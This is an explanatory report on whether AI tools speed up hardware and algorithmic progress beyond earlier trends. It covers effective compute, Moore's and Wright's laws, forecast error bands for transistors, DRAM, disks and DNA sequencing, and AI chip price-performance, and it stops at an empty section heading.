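# Whether AI speeds up hardware and algorithms beyond their earlier trends

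## What it means for AI to speed up hardware and algorithms

Computer hardware and algorithms have both improved exponentially for decades. Chipmakers sold more computation per dollar each year, and programmers found ways to reach the same result with fewer operations, almost entirely without help from AI systems. AI systems now do some of this work. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, they wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Determining whether such help makes hardware and algorithms improve faster is harder than measuring how much code AI writes, because both were already improving quickly.

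### Dollars, operations and performance

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers over a very long series of calculations. The total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute. The amount of compute a developer can buy with a given budget depends on price-performance, the computation obtained per dollar (for chips, usually operations per second per dollar of chip price). The performance it gets from that compute depends on algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which doubles if a new method reaches the same score with half the operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this as two successive conversions, from dollars to operations and from operations to performance.

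In their example, training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also report that the price-performance of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, better chips would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and better algorithms by a factor of about 40. Together that is a factor of about 160, not far from the actual fall of more than 200.

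Spending is the third source of progress. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a training run at 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, for a total of 10²⁴ operations. A year later it spends twice as much, its chips deliver 1.5 times the computation per dollar, and its methods need only a third of the operations for the same result. Its training compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has grown by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, so the new model is as good as one trained with the old methods and 9 times the original compute.

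Real figures multiply in roughly the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the industry, has the cost of frontier training runs growing 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49 times. The product is 5.2, and Epoch's figure for the growth of training compute is 5 times a year. (The chip figure covers only the years since 2023 and the compute figure those since 2020, so the close match is partly luck.)

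Effective compute can be calculated only after someone chooses which measure of performance to hold fixed, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, and a method may save a lot of computation on one measure and little on another. It may also save more in large models than in small ones. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that saves a factor of two in a model with 10⁵ parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a factor of ten in one with 10¹⁵. Because a single number can't describe such scale-dependent improvements, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function f(C) of compute, such that a run of size C/f(C) with the new algorithm matches a run of size C with the old one. Under this definition, a developer can record a higher algorithmic efficiency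 by moving to bigger runs, without having had a new idea.

### Fast growth and acceleration

Quantities that multiply are easiest to read on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Multiplying factors means adding their heights on this scale. In the imaginary developer's ninefold gain, better algorithms account for half of the height, spending for a little under a third, and cheaper chips for the rest. Growth at a steady percentage rate appears as a straight line.

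Acceleration means that the yearly percentage growth rate rises, which bends the line on the logarithmic plot upwards. An index that goes 100, 200, 400, 800 in successive years has not accelerated, because it grows by 100% every year. It only seems to take off on an ordinary graph because it adds more each year than the year before. A technology that used to improve by 5% a year and now improves by 8% is accelerating, while one that improves tenfold every year is not.

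In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Steady improvement of about 2.5 times a year would produce that total, but so would a slow start followed by a surge after AI coding tools arrived. Even a total this large therefore doesn't show whether progress sped up.

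Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a straight line is a special case. With a fixed amount of research, a technology's growth rate may fall, hold constant or rise as the technology advances, and it holds constant only at the exact boundary between the other two cases. Where the record shows a long straight line, something has usually kept the rate from falling. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. The most obvious explanation, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is that researchers find the easy ideas first.

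### Three claims about AI's part

Someone who says that AI speeds up research may mean one of three things:

1. AI contributes something. An AI system did some of the work behind a better chip or a better training method. This can be true even if the technology improves no faster for it, for instance because engineers would have found the same thing at about the same time.
2. AI offsets rising difficulty, and so keeps a trend going that would otherwise have flattened.
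3. AI raises the rate above what it would have been without AI, and by more than rising difficulty takes away, so that the technology outruns its own earlier trend.

Telling these apart requires two rates. The baseline trend is the rate at which the technology improved before AI systems contributed significantly to improving it, and it can in principle be measured from old records. The counterfactual rate, which nobody observes, is the rate at which the technology would improve now if AI systems took no part in the research.

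The invented series below shows why this matters. The second column is the index an observer measures. The other two show what the index would have been without AI under two different scenarios.

| Year | Measured index | Without AI, where AI does nothing | Without AI, where AI prevents a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 360 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 576 |
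| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 806 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 968 |

The measured index doubles every year, so it makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Two different worlds fit that line. In the first, AI has no effect on the index. In the second, growth without AI would have dropped from 100% in the first year to 80%, 60%, 40% and finally 20%, and the index would have ended at less than a third of its measured value. Measuring the index more precisely would not show which world is the real one.

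In the second world, the rate in year 5 is 100% with AI and would be 20% without it. Progress has still not accelerated, because 100% is also the baseline trend. So AI can raise the rate a lot without bending the trend line upward. And if the line does bend upward, that alone does not prove that AI caused it.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI research in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation. They write that large accelerations become more plausible if AI systems automate a quickly rising share of frontier research. But faster inputs to research do not guarantee faster outputs, because research may need more automation just to maintain its current pace. This is a caution about what can be inferred, not a finding that AI only maintains the pace. The most helpful records (internal productivity figures,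 logs of code changes) belong to the AI companies.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects more from automation. It accepts that research gets harder but argues that automation could raise research output by far more than growing difficulty lowers it. It leaves open whether AI research already faces the slowdown or will first see a jump in productivity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasting experts how likely it was that, in the next few years, progress equal to that of 2018–2024 would occur within two years, which would triple the earlier pace rather than just maintain it. Their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

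### Research tools and research money

AI can also affect the pace of research through money. AI products bring in revenue and attract investors, and the companies spend the proceeds on chips, experiments and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues model this funding loop separately from the one in which AI systems do research, and consider it self-evident that the funding loop already operates inside AI firms. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

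Suppose that a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency doubled every year until 2024 and has tripled every year since. Over the same period, the laboratory quadrupled its research staff and its experimental compute (the computation used for research runs rather than for training a released model), and its engineers started to use AI coding tools. Efficiency began to grow faster just as the tools arrived, but the larger budget alone may explain the change. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of the acceleration that would disappear if the laboratory had the same budget but no AI systems for its researchers to use.

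The question of whether AI speeds up hardware and algorithms concerns AI as a research tool. In a sense, AI also caused the larger budget, but it did so by creating demand, as video games did for better graphics chips. Demand can produce gains that look like the effect of AI research tools. In hardware, it can also hide that effect, because a rush of buyers may push up chip prices while the chips improve.

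The two channels, money and tools, are hard to separate in practice. Laboratories spend part of their budgets on running the AI systems that do research, so the two grow together. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how large that part is.

### A feedback loop older than AI

Computers have long helped to design computers. Chan and colleagues mention that better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design the next chips. The semiconductor industry has tried to estimate what this software was worth. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared forecast, estimated in *2001 Design* (2001) that designing one chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million, and would have cost $342 million without the advances in design technology made between 1993 and 2001. Andrew Kahng, an engineer at the University of California San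 Diego who worked on the roadmap, later gave a wider gap for a portable consumer chip of 2011, which he put at $40 million with the advances of 1993–2009 and $7.7 billion without them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* recounts his talk.

These figures estimate what designs would have cost without better tools. The larger one is not a realistic budget, since no company would have paid $7.7 billion to design a consumer chip. It would have designed a simpler one. Still, the case looks a lot like the second claim. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, as Moore's law describes, and it grew faster than designers' ability to use them. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* describes better design tools as offsetting that growth and keeping design costs manageable. By these estimates, the tools cut design costs by a factor of about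 20 in one case and almost 200 in the other, and the industry needed those savings to stay on its trend.

All of this is part of the baseline trend, so the baseline already contains a feedback loop. A demonstration that AI helps to design the chips it runs on therefore shows that the loop still exists, but not whether it has become stronger, which is what matters here. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" tends to obscure this distinction. Whitfill and Cunningham, researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, observe that some people use it for any feedback at all, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement without human involvement. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ from earlier technologies because, as AI systems take over more research tasks from people, each advance in software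 speeds up a larger part of the research. That is a reason to expect the third claim to come true at some point, but only evidence about rates of progress can show whether it has.

Some of that evidence comes from long-run data on prices and performance, and from statistical tests of whether the rate of improvement has changed. Documented cases of AI-made improvements, experiments with and without AI tools, and company records give more direct evidence about AI's contribution. Growth models relate gains in researchers' productivity to how fast a technology improves.

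## Past rates of improvement in disks, transistors, memory and DNA sequencing

Transistors, memory chips, hard disks and DNA sequencing were all getting cheaper very quickly before AI systems contributed materially to improving them. Researchers have compiled yearly figures for each, so these four technologies are well suited to measuring a baseline trend. The estimated baseline depends on which formula describes the trend, how far costs normally stray from it, and which years are included.

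### Progress by the calendar and progress by the factory

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, proposed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip doubles every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes the law as an observation of a long-run trend, "not a law of nature". Economists have since extended it to other technologies. In the general version, a technology's cost depends only on time, following p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt), where t is the time in years and μ is a negative number specific to the technology.

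Wright's law, an older alternative, says that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. Theodore Wright found this pattern in 1936 when studying aeroplane manufacturing. In symbols, cost is proportional to x^ω, where x is cumulative production and ω is negative. The usual interpretation is that manufacturers learn by doing, so the cost of a product would stop falling if they stopped making it.

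The two laws sound very different but are hard to tell apart. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared them by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to some past year and checking its forecasts against what happened next. Across 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years, Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind. Some technologies were easier to forecast than others, and these differences were about ten times as large as the differences between the formulas.

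They also tried a formula by the economist William Nordhaus in which both time and cumulative production lower the cost. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, so they dropped it. They took its failure as a sign that learning is hard to separate from outside sources of progress. Anyone who tries to estimate AI's share of falling costs from a couple of decades of prices will run into the same problem.

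Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found a similar near-tie across 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They explained it using Devendra Sahal's 1979 observation that if cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r while cost changes exponentially at rate μ, Wright's law holds automatically, with ω = μ/r. In their transistor data, r is 0.58 and μ is −0.50, so ω should be about −0.86. Their direct estimate is −0.85, which means that cost falls by 45% with every doubling of the number of transistors ever made. Annual production fluctuates, but cumulative production is much smoother, so it closely resembles a steady time trend.

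Wright's law also had an advantage in these hindcasts because Lafond and colleagues used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

Moore's law and Wright's law perform almost equally well, but their forecasts diverge if demand from AI speeds up production. Suppose orders from AI companies raised the growth of cumulative transistor production from 79% a year to 112%. Moore's law would still forecast that the cost of a transistor falls by 39% a year. Wright's law, with Lafond and colleagues' estimate of ω, would forecast a fall of 47%, because under that law demand alone can make hardware costs fall faster.

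Rising production may not be what drives costs down, since cheaper products also sell better. The two effects are difficult to disentangle in most settings, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. To find a case where low prices could not have caused the demand, Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer studied military production in the Second World War.

### A trend whose shocks accumulate

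A baseline needs a margin of error as well as a slope. One way to estimate both is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and measure how far the points scatter around it. This method assumes that every deviation is temporary. If memory is unusually cheap this year, the method predicts that next year's price will be back on trend.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue for a random walk with drift instead. Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. Then

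y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a lucky year lowers the cost for good. The shocks add up.

To forecast τ years ahead, one takes today's value and adds τ times the estimated drift. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks arrive every year. Independent shocks add their variances, so after τ years they contribute τK².
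- The drift is only an estimate. An average over m past yearly changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which contributes τ²K²/m.

Together the variance of the error is K² × A, with

A = τ + τ²/m.

Errors therefore grow with the horizon even if the drift is known perfectly, and if the drift must be estimated, the second term eventually dominates. Because K is also an estimate, the edges of the forecast band come from Student's t distribution with m−1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution when there are few data points.

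Farmer and Lafond tested this on the 53 of 66 technologies whose improvement was statistically significant. Exponential improvement is common but far from universal; the cost of nuclear electricity, for example, rose by about 0.13 a year on the logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as expected from the formula, but the squared errors were about twice as large overall as the simple model predicted.

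The likely cause is autocorrelation, meaning that a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ, the fraction of last year's shock that carries over into this year, and found that θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors. They also found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years, so extrapolating a baseline that far may be slightly optimistic.

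### How large a departure would be surprising

The table below uses the model to put a number on "faster than before" over five years. A yearly change of −0.50 in the logarithm of cost multiplies the cost by e^(−0.50) = 0.61, a fall of 39%. The last two columns give the total fall in cost beyond which a technology would be improving faster than the 95% forecast band allows.

| Technology | Yearly values | Mean yearly log change | Noise (K) | Expected fall in 5 years | Edge of band, no autocorrelation | Edge of band, θ = 0.63 |
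|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 12 times | 39 times | 56 times |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 9.5 times | 60 times | 106 times |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 0.32 | 18 times | 98 times | 166 times |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 67 times | 8,600 times | 38,000 times |

The drifts, the noise and the number of yearly values come from Farmer and Lafond. The sequencing series starts in 2001, and all four series end before the paper's date of November 2015. For transistors, 38 yearly values give m = 37 yearly changes. For τ = 5, A = 5 + 25/37 = 5.68. The standard error is the square root of A, 2.38, times K = 0.24, or 0.57. Under the t distribution, the upper edge of the 95% band is 2.03 standard errors, or 1.16, above the expected change of 5 × 0.50 = 2.50. That puts the edge at 3.66, and e^3.66 is about 39.

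Transistor costs would have to fall by 52% a year for five years, compared with 39% a year in the past. The yearly rate would have to rise from 36% to 56% for DRAM and from 44% to 60% for hard disks. With autocorrelation, the required rates are higher still, at 55% for transistors, 61% for DRAM and 64% for hard disks.

It is unclear how much weight the last column deserves. The value of 0.63 is a compromise across many technologies, and Farmer and Lafond's separate estimates for these four are much lower, ranging from −0.15 for disks to 0.26 for sequencing. However, they used a common value because they consider separate estimates unreliable for short series. It is safest to assume that the edge lies between the two columns.

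More years of data make smaller accelerations detectable. To stand out after one year, transistor costs would have to fall by 63% in that year. Over five years they would have to fall by 52% a year, and over ten years by 49% a year. These figures assume no autocorrelation. Even so, if AI increased the yearly fall in transistor costs from 39% to 45%, the change would be worth a great deal of money but would stay inside the band for decades.

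This limits what anyone can conclude from a price series that looks normal. The series would also look normal if AI tools had made hardware improve modestly faster. A single technology outside its band is weak evidence too when many people are watching many technologies, because about one in forty, or one or two out of 53, should fall past the fast edge by chance.

Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less steadily. Across all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K, the measure of this noise, is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. They know of no prior reason to expect this relationship. It predicts a K of 0.40 for transistors, but the actual value is 0.24, so transistors are unusually steady for how fast they improve. Even so, a fall would still have to be 39-fold to stand out.

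### What counts as a unit, and who sets the price

All of these rates describe the cost of one unit, but some units change in quality over time. Unlike a kilowatt-hour of electricity, a television set has improved over the decades, and Farmer and Lafond's data do not correct for better pictures. Nagy and colleagues point out in their 2013 paper that a transistor inside a modern chip may perform quite differently from a transistor made as a separate component. A series in dollars per transistor leaves out any gain in speed.

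The choice of measure can even determine whether a technology appears to be improving at all. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) mentions that the clock frequency of microprocessors stopped following its trend while other measures of the same chips kept following theirs. The number of processor cores per chip only began to rise late. Progress would therefore have seemed to collapse if measured by clock frequency and to take off if measured by core counts. To avoid this, researchers have to choose the measure before looking at the recent data.

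Early data on sequencing costs were very hard to find, according to Carlson (2022), who plotted the costs of sequencing and synthesis. Sequencing was labour-intensive and its cost varied a lot between laboratories. Carlson resisted the name "Carlson curves" for his plots for years because the curves are "just data rather than a law of the universe".

A manufacturer's cost per unit is closer to what engineers improve than the price, which includes the profit margin. Lafond and colleagues would have preferred costs but often had to use prices, which biases the trend whenever margins change. If a chip's manufacturing cost falls from $100 to $70 while a shortage lets the seller raise the price from $200 to $210, the price data show a slight setback even though the chip became 30% cheaper to make.

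Memory has had several episodes like this. *Trends in Computing (2011)*, a page on the University of British Columbia's computer science site, describes a huge disruption in memory prices at the end of 2001, apparently due to price fixing. It also gives a doubling time for memory per dollar of 53 months in October 1995, compared with an average of about 18 months in the long record. The recent memory shortage also shows that prices can rise while the technology improves. These episodes don't invalidate the bands in the table, since past price shocks are part of the noise. But some of that noise comes from markets, so cost data, where they exist, would give a tighter baseline.

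### Breaks that did not need AI

A structural break is a date when the underlying rate of improvement changes, as opposed to a run of unusual shocks around the same rate. Breaks were not especially rare before AI, so finding one now is less informative than it would be if they had been.

The most dramatic one is in DNA sequencing. Around 2008, the large sequencing centres replaced the older Sanger method with machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. On the figures of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome was about $7 million in October 2007 and about $340,000 a year later. That is a 21-fold fall in a year. At Farmer and Lafond's average rate, the cost would have fallen by a factor of 2.3. (The neural networks that some newer sequencing machines use came later.)

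This one episode explains a lot about the strange 8,600 in the table. The standard deviation of the yearly changes in sequencing costs, 0.83, is about as large as their average, because a few extraordinary years are mixed in with ordinary ones. Even with that much variation, the band for a single year ends at a 15-fold fall, and the fall with the new machines was larger. A baseline that includes the switch treats further changes of that kind as nearly normal, while one that leaves it out would have flagged the 2008 fall as a break from the trend, though AI had nothing to do with it. Choosing between them is a judgment about whether sequencing, without AI, was due for another such change.

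Hard disks, by contrast, fell below their earlier trend. *Trends in Computing (2011)* shows disk capacity per dollar growing exponentially until late 2011, when floods hit Thailand. The floods knocked out a quarter of the world's disk manufacturing capacity, according to the course project *Laws of Accelerating Change*. Capacity per dollar then fell at a rate that would have halved it in about seven years, give or take almost three. Prices recovered, but disks have since got cheaper much more slowly than the 44% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data. The initial price rise was a supply shock and the later slowdown was a change in the trend, but for a couple of years nobody could have distinguished the two using prices alone.

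The fall in memory prices slowed too. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses prices collected by the computer scientist John McCallum to calculate that a gigabyte of DRAM got 36% cheaper per year between 1957 and 2018, the same rate as in Farmer and Lafond's data. From 2010 onwards, however, the price fell by only 15% a year. A second data set, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, gives 12%.

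The slowdown in DRAM's price decline from 36% to 15% a year is consistent with a random walk, although it looks like an obvious break by eye. Eight years at the old rate would have cut the price by a factor of 37, and eight years at 15% cut it by a factor of 3.7. With Farmer and Lafond's figures for DRAM and no autocorrelation, the slow edge of the 95% band after eight years is a factor of 3.3, so the slowdown is just inside the band. A decline of 12% a year gives a factor of 2.8, which is just outside. With autocorrelation (θ = 0.63), the edge moves to 1.5, and both data sets are well inside the band. Choosing 2010 as the starting point after seeing the slowdown also makes the test too likely to find a break.

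So a technology's rate of improvement can fall by more than half for most of a decade without a clear statistical signal, and the same must be true of a speed-up of similar size.

Improvement in energy efficiency has also slowed. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* summarises estimates that computer performance per watt doubled every 1.5 years between 1945 and 2000, but that by 2015 the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.5 years, which means annual improvement fell from 59% to 32%. Growth in the number of components per chip slowed more gradually. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts how the doubling time rose from one year to 18 months and then to two years. The same paper discusses describing the data with S-shaped curves, in which progress in a technology first speeds up and then slows down as the technology matures. If a long trend is a series of such curves,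 each new generation of technology begins with what looks like an acceleration.

Researchers have no agreed way to choose between these shapes. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate trends and noted that the field has no generally accepted best method. The commonly used data set is also old, and Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2026) still draws on Farmer and Lafond's figures, with minor processing.

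Because of these slowdowns, whether AI appears to have sped up progress depends on the years used as the baseline, so anyone claiming an acceleration needs to state them. Suppose that AI-designed chips brought the doubling time of performance per watt back to 1.5 years. That would be a large acceleration compared with 2015, but none compared with 1945–2000. It could still fit the second of the three claims about AI, that AI keeps a trend going that had begun to flatten.

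### The research effort behind a steady line

Chip density kept growing by about 35% a year, in line with Moore's law, but sustaining that growth took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures this effort as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing spending on semiconductor research and development by the wage of skilled workers. That number grew by about 7% a year, to more than 18 times its level in the early 1970s.

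A research workforce the size of the industry's in the early 1970s, working on recent chips at this lower productivity, would raise density by about 2% a year (35% divided by 18). This differs somewhat from what would have happened if the industry had never expanded its workforce, because chips would then be less advanced and the easier ideas would still be undiscovered.

Based on these figures, if the human workforce stopped growing, AI tools would have to raise its effective size by about 7% a year, doubling it each decade, just to keep Moore's law at its historical pace. Chip designers could therefore correctly report that AI had doubled their productivity even if density had grown no faster than it did in the 1980s.

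The baseline trend therefore already includes the effect of decades of growth in research staff. The price series in the table do not measure that growth, so separating the effect of AI tools from that of bigger research budgets also requires data on research effort.

### Longer records bend upwards

Over a century or more, progress in computing doesn't fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is the baseline used so far, allowing for noise and occasional breaks.

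In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six series, two each for data storage, data transmission and calculation speed. One series in each pair measured performance per dollar, and the other measured absolute performance or, for storage, capacity per unit of volume. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century, with punch cards, single cables and mechanical calculators. They fitted each series with a curve whose shape parameter, λ, is zero for an ordinary exponential and negative if the doubling time shrinks over time. In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant amount.

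This curve reaches infinity in a finite year, which is physically impossible, so it must stop describing the data at some point. Nagy and colleagues found the uncertainty in that year much too large to give a meaningful date. In their tests, a double exponential, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially, fit the data about as well, as did two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, with a faster rate after it.

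The last of these matches Nordhaus's 2007 conclusion, based on his own measurements of computer speed, that "there was a major break in the trend around World War II". But AI Impacts, which reproduces one of his data sets in *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, warns that the data appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude.

The baseline depends on whether the long-run rate of improvement jumped once or has been rising all along. If it jumped once, around the 1940s, when electronics replaced mechanical calculators, it has been roughly constant since then, and an acceleration in the 2020s would be a departure from the trend. If the doubling time has been shrinking all along, some acceleration is part of the trend. For example, if a technology's doubling time shrinks from 2 years to 1.8 over a decade, in line with earlier decades, its growth rate rises from 41% to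 47% a year. An analyst who assumed a constant growth rate would attribute the extra six percentage points to something new in that decade, most obviously AI.

The data can't settle this, because the penalised measures of fit that Nagy and colleagues computed were too close to rank the alternatives. Only the simple exponential clearly did worse. They pass on a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson about broken trends: "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Their own curves include only record-setting machines, because the historical data have too many gaps to follow every machine, and they fitted the curves to past data without testing them on later years.

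People have long observed that progress in computing is accelerating. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray described a hundred years of exponential growth and added that progress seemed to be accelerating. Growth in performance per watt began to slow about a year later.

Faster-than-exponential trends also appear outside computing. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports one in small arms, from bows to modern rifles, that lasted about 800 years. The paper measures weapons with a formula that combines several of their attributes, which it found by searching for a formula that would produce a regular trend. The energy of the projectile alone followed no exponential or faster-than-exponential trend. The small arms case is therefore weaker evidence than a trend in a measure chosen in advance, because a search over many formulas is more likely to produce a smooth curve.

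Farmer and Lafond cite the long-run studies and suggest that Moore's law may be a fair approximation over spans of 50 years or less. This compromise seems reasonable for most purposes, and 50 years is long enough to compare the 2020s with the decades just before them. But a straight line fitted to those decades only approximates a curve that may have been bending upwards for a century and that, for memory, disks and energy efficiency, bent downwards shortly before AI tools arrived. One should therefore expect small departures from the line in either direction, even if AI has no effect.

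## The price and performance of AI chips

AI companies train and run their models on AI chips, processors specialised for doing many multiplications and additions at once. The largest supplier is Nvidia, which first sold its graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games. Google designs its own chips, the TPU series, and Amazon designs the Trainium series. Chip designers began to use machine learning in their work around 2020, so if AI tools have sped up hardware by much, the effect should be visible in the price and performance of these chips.

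### Current and earlier rates

Chip performance per dollar, which contributes to the growth of training compute, rose 49% a year according to a series by Epoch AI. For each quarter, the series divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold that quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. It covers 24 chip models from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Chips that sell in large numbers count for more, so the series tracks the performance an average dollar bought rather than what the best chip offered.

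The table compares this with other Epoch AI estimates. The rows for 2010–2023 convert the doubling times in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) into yearly rates. The 16-bit speeds come from Epoch AI's chip-by-chip data, and the newer efficiency figure from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). (A chip can store each number with 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer, and it calculates faster with fewer.)

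| Measure | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 36–66% |
| Performance per dollar, 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 39% | 27–54% |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit | to 2025 | 36% | none given |
| Speed per chip, 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 35% | 31–39% |
| Energy efficiency, leading chips | to 2024 | 40% | none given |
| Energy efficiency, 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 26% | 23–29% |
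| Memory capacity | 2010–2023 | 19% | 12–26% |
| Memory bandwidth | 2010–2023 | 19% | 15–26% |

The figures for energy efficiency don't agree well. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% figure but adds that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which would be 29% a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times the computation per watt of the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32% a year. None of these rates is clearly faster than the 32% a year for computers in general around 2015.

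Memory improves at about half the pace of calculation. A chip that calculates twice as fast but can't fetch numbers from memory any faster spends more of its time waiting, so peak speed overstates the gain for some uses, though it can understate it for others. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while 8-bit computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. The index is new, so there is no earlier rate to compare this with.

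Whether 49% a year is faster than the earlier trend depends on which older series it is compared with. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell by 39% a year, so a dollar bought 65% more transistors each year, a faster rate than the 49% for AI chips. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, estimated that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years (78% a year), but that the recent pace was closer to ten times every twelve years (21% a year). She warned that the data were messy, with errors that hardly matter over a century but can be larger than a few years of progress.

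Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended William Nordhaus's long series to 2022, using the scores of ordinary processors on standard test programs. They too found a slowdown, starting around 2015, although the cost of computation kept falling rapidly when they included specialised chips and cloud computing. In an older Epoch AI comparison, the performance per dollar of top GPUs doubled every 2.95 years (26% a year). A separate estimate for 16-bit arithmetic put the doubling time at 2.3 years (35% a year). Rahman (2024), writing for Epoch AI, gave a similar rate in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*.

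### What makes a newer chip faster

AI chips are improving partly because manufacturers continue to fit more transistors into the same area, which lets a chip do more calculations at once.

Nvidia can also use more silicon per chip. A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one piece, and the largest AI chips are already close to that limit. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the GB200, gets around it by using advanced packaging to join two large pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip. Packaging also places stacks of fast memory beside the processor. The resulting chip is much faster than one with a single piece of silicon, but it costs more to make, so speed per chip is a poor guide to speed per dollar.

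Other gains come from specialising chips for AI. Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre chips have included matrix units, circuits that carry out a block of these multiplications with a single instruction. General-purpose circuits do much less work per instruction, so they have to fetch and decode more instructions to do the same multiplications.

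Engineers found that neural networks still work with less precise numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs a smaller circuit to multiply. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI found that 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units was on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. On Nvidia's H100 it was about 15 times as fast, partly because Nvidia optimised the chip for such formats.

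The split between general and specialised gains is uncertain. Epoch AI has attributed about 20% a year to growth in raw operations per second, with matrix units and lower precision adding to that. It estimates that total machine-learning performance per chip has grown by a factor of 1.6 a year since 2015, which would leave about 33% a year for specialisation. If raw growth is instead 35% a year, as in the table, specialisation contributes about 19% a year.

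Chips can't keep gaining performance from lower precision for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which together give a gain of about eight times, and a number can't have fewer than one bit. Epoch AI considers most of the easy gains to have been captured by 2025. Unless another source of gains replaces lower precision, the rate at which AI chips would improve without AI's help should fall, and a steady trend over the next few years would need explaining.

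### One generation in a fixed number format

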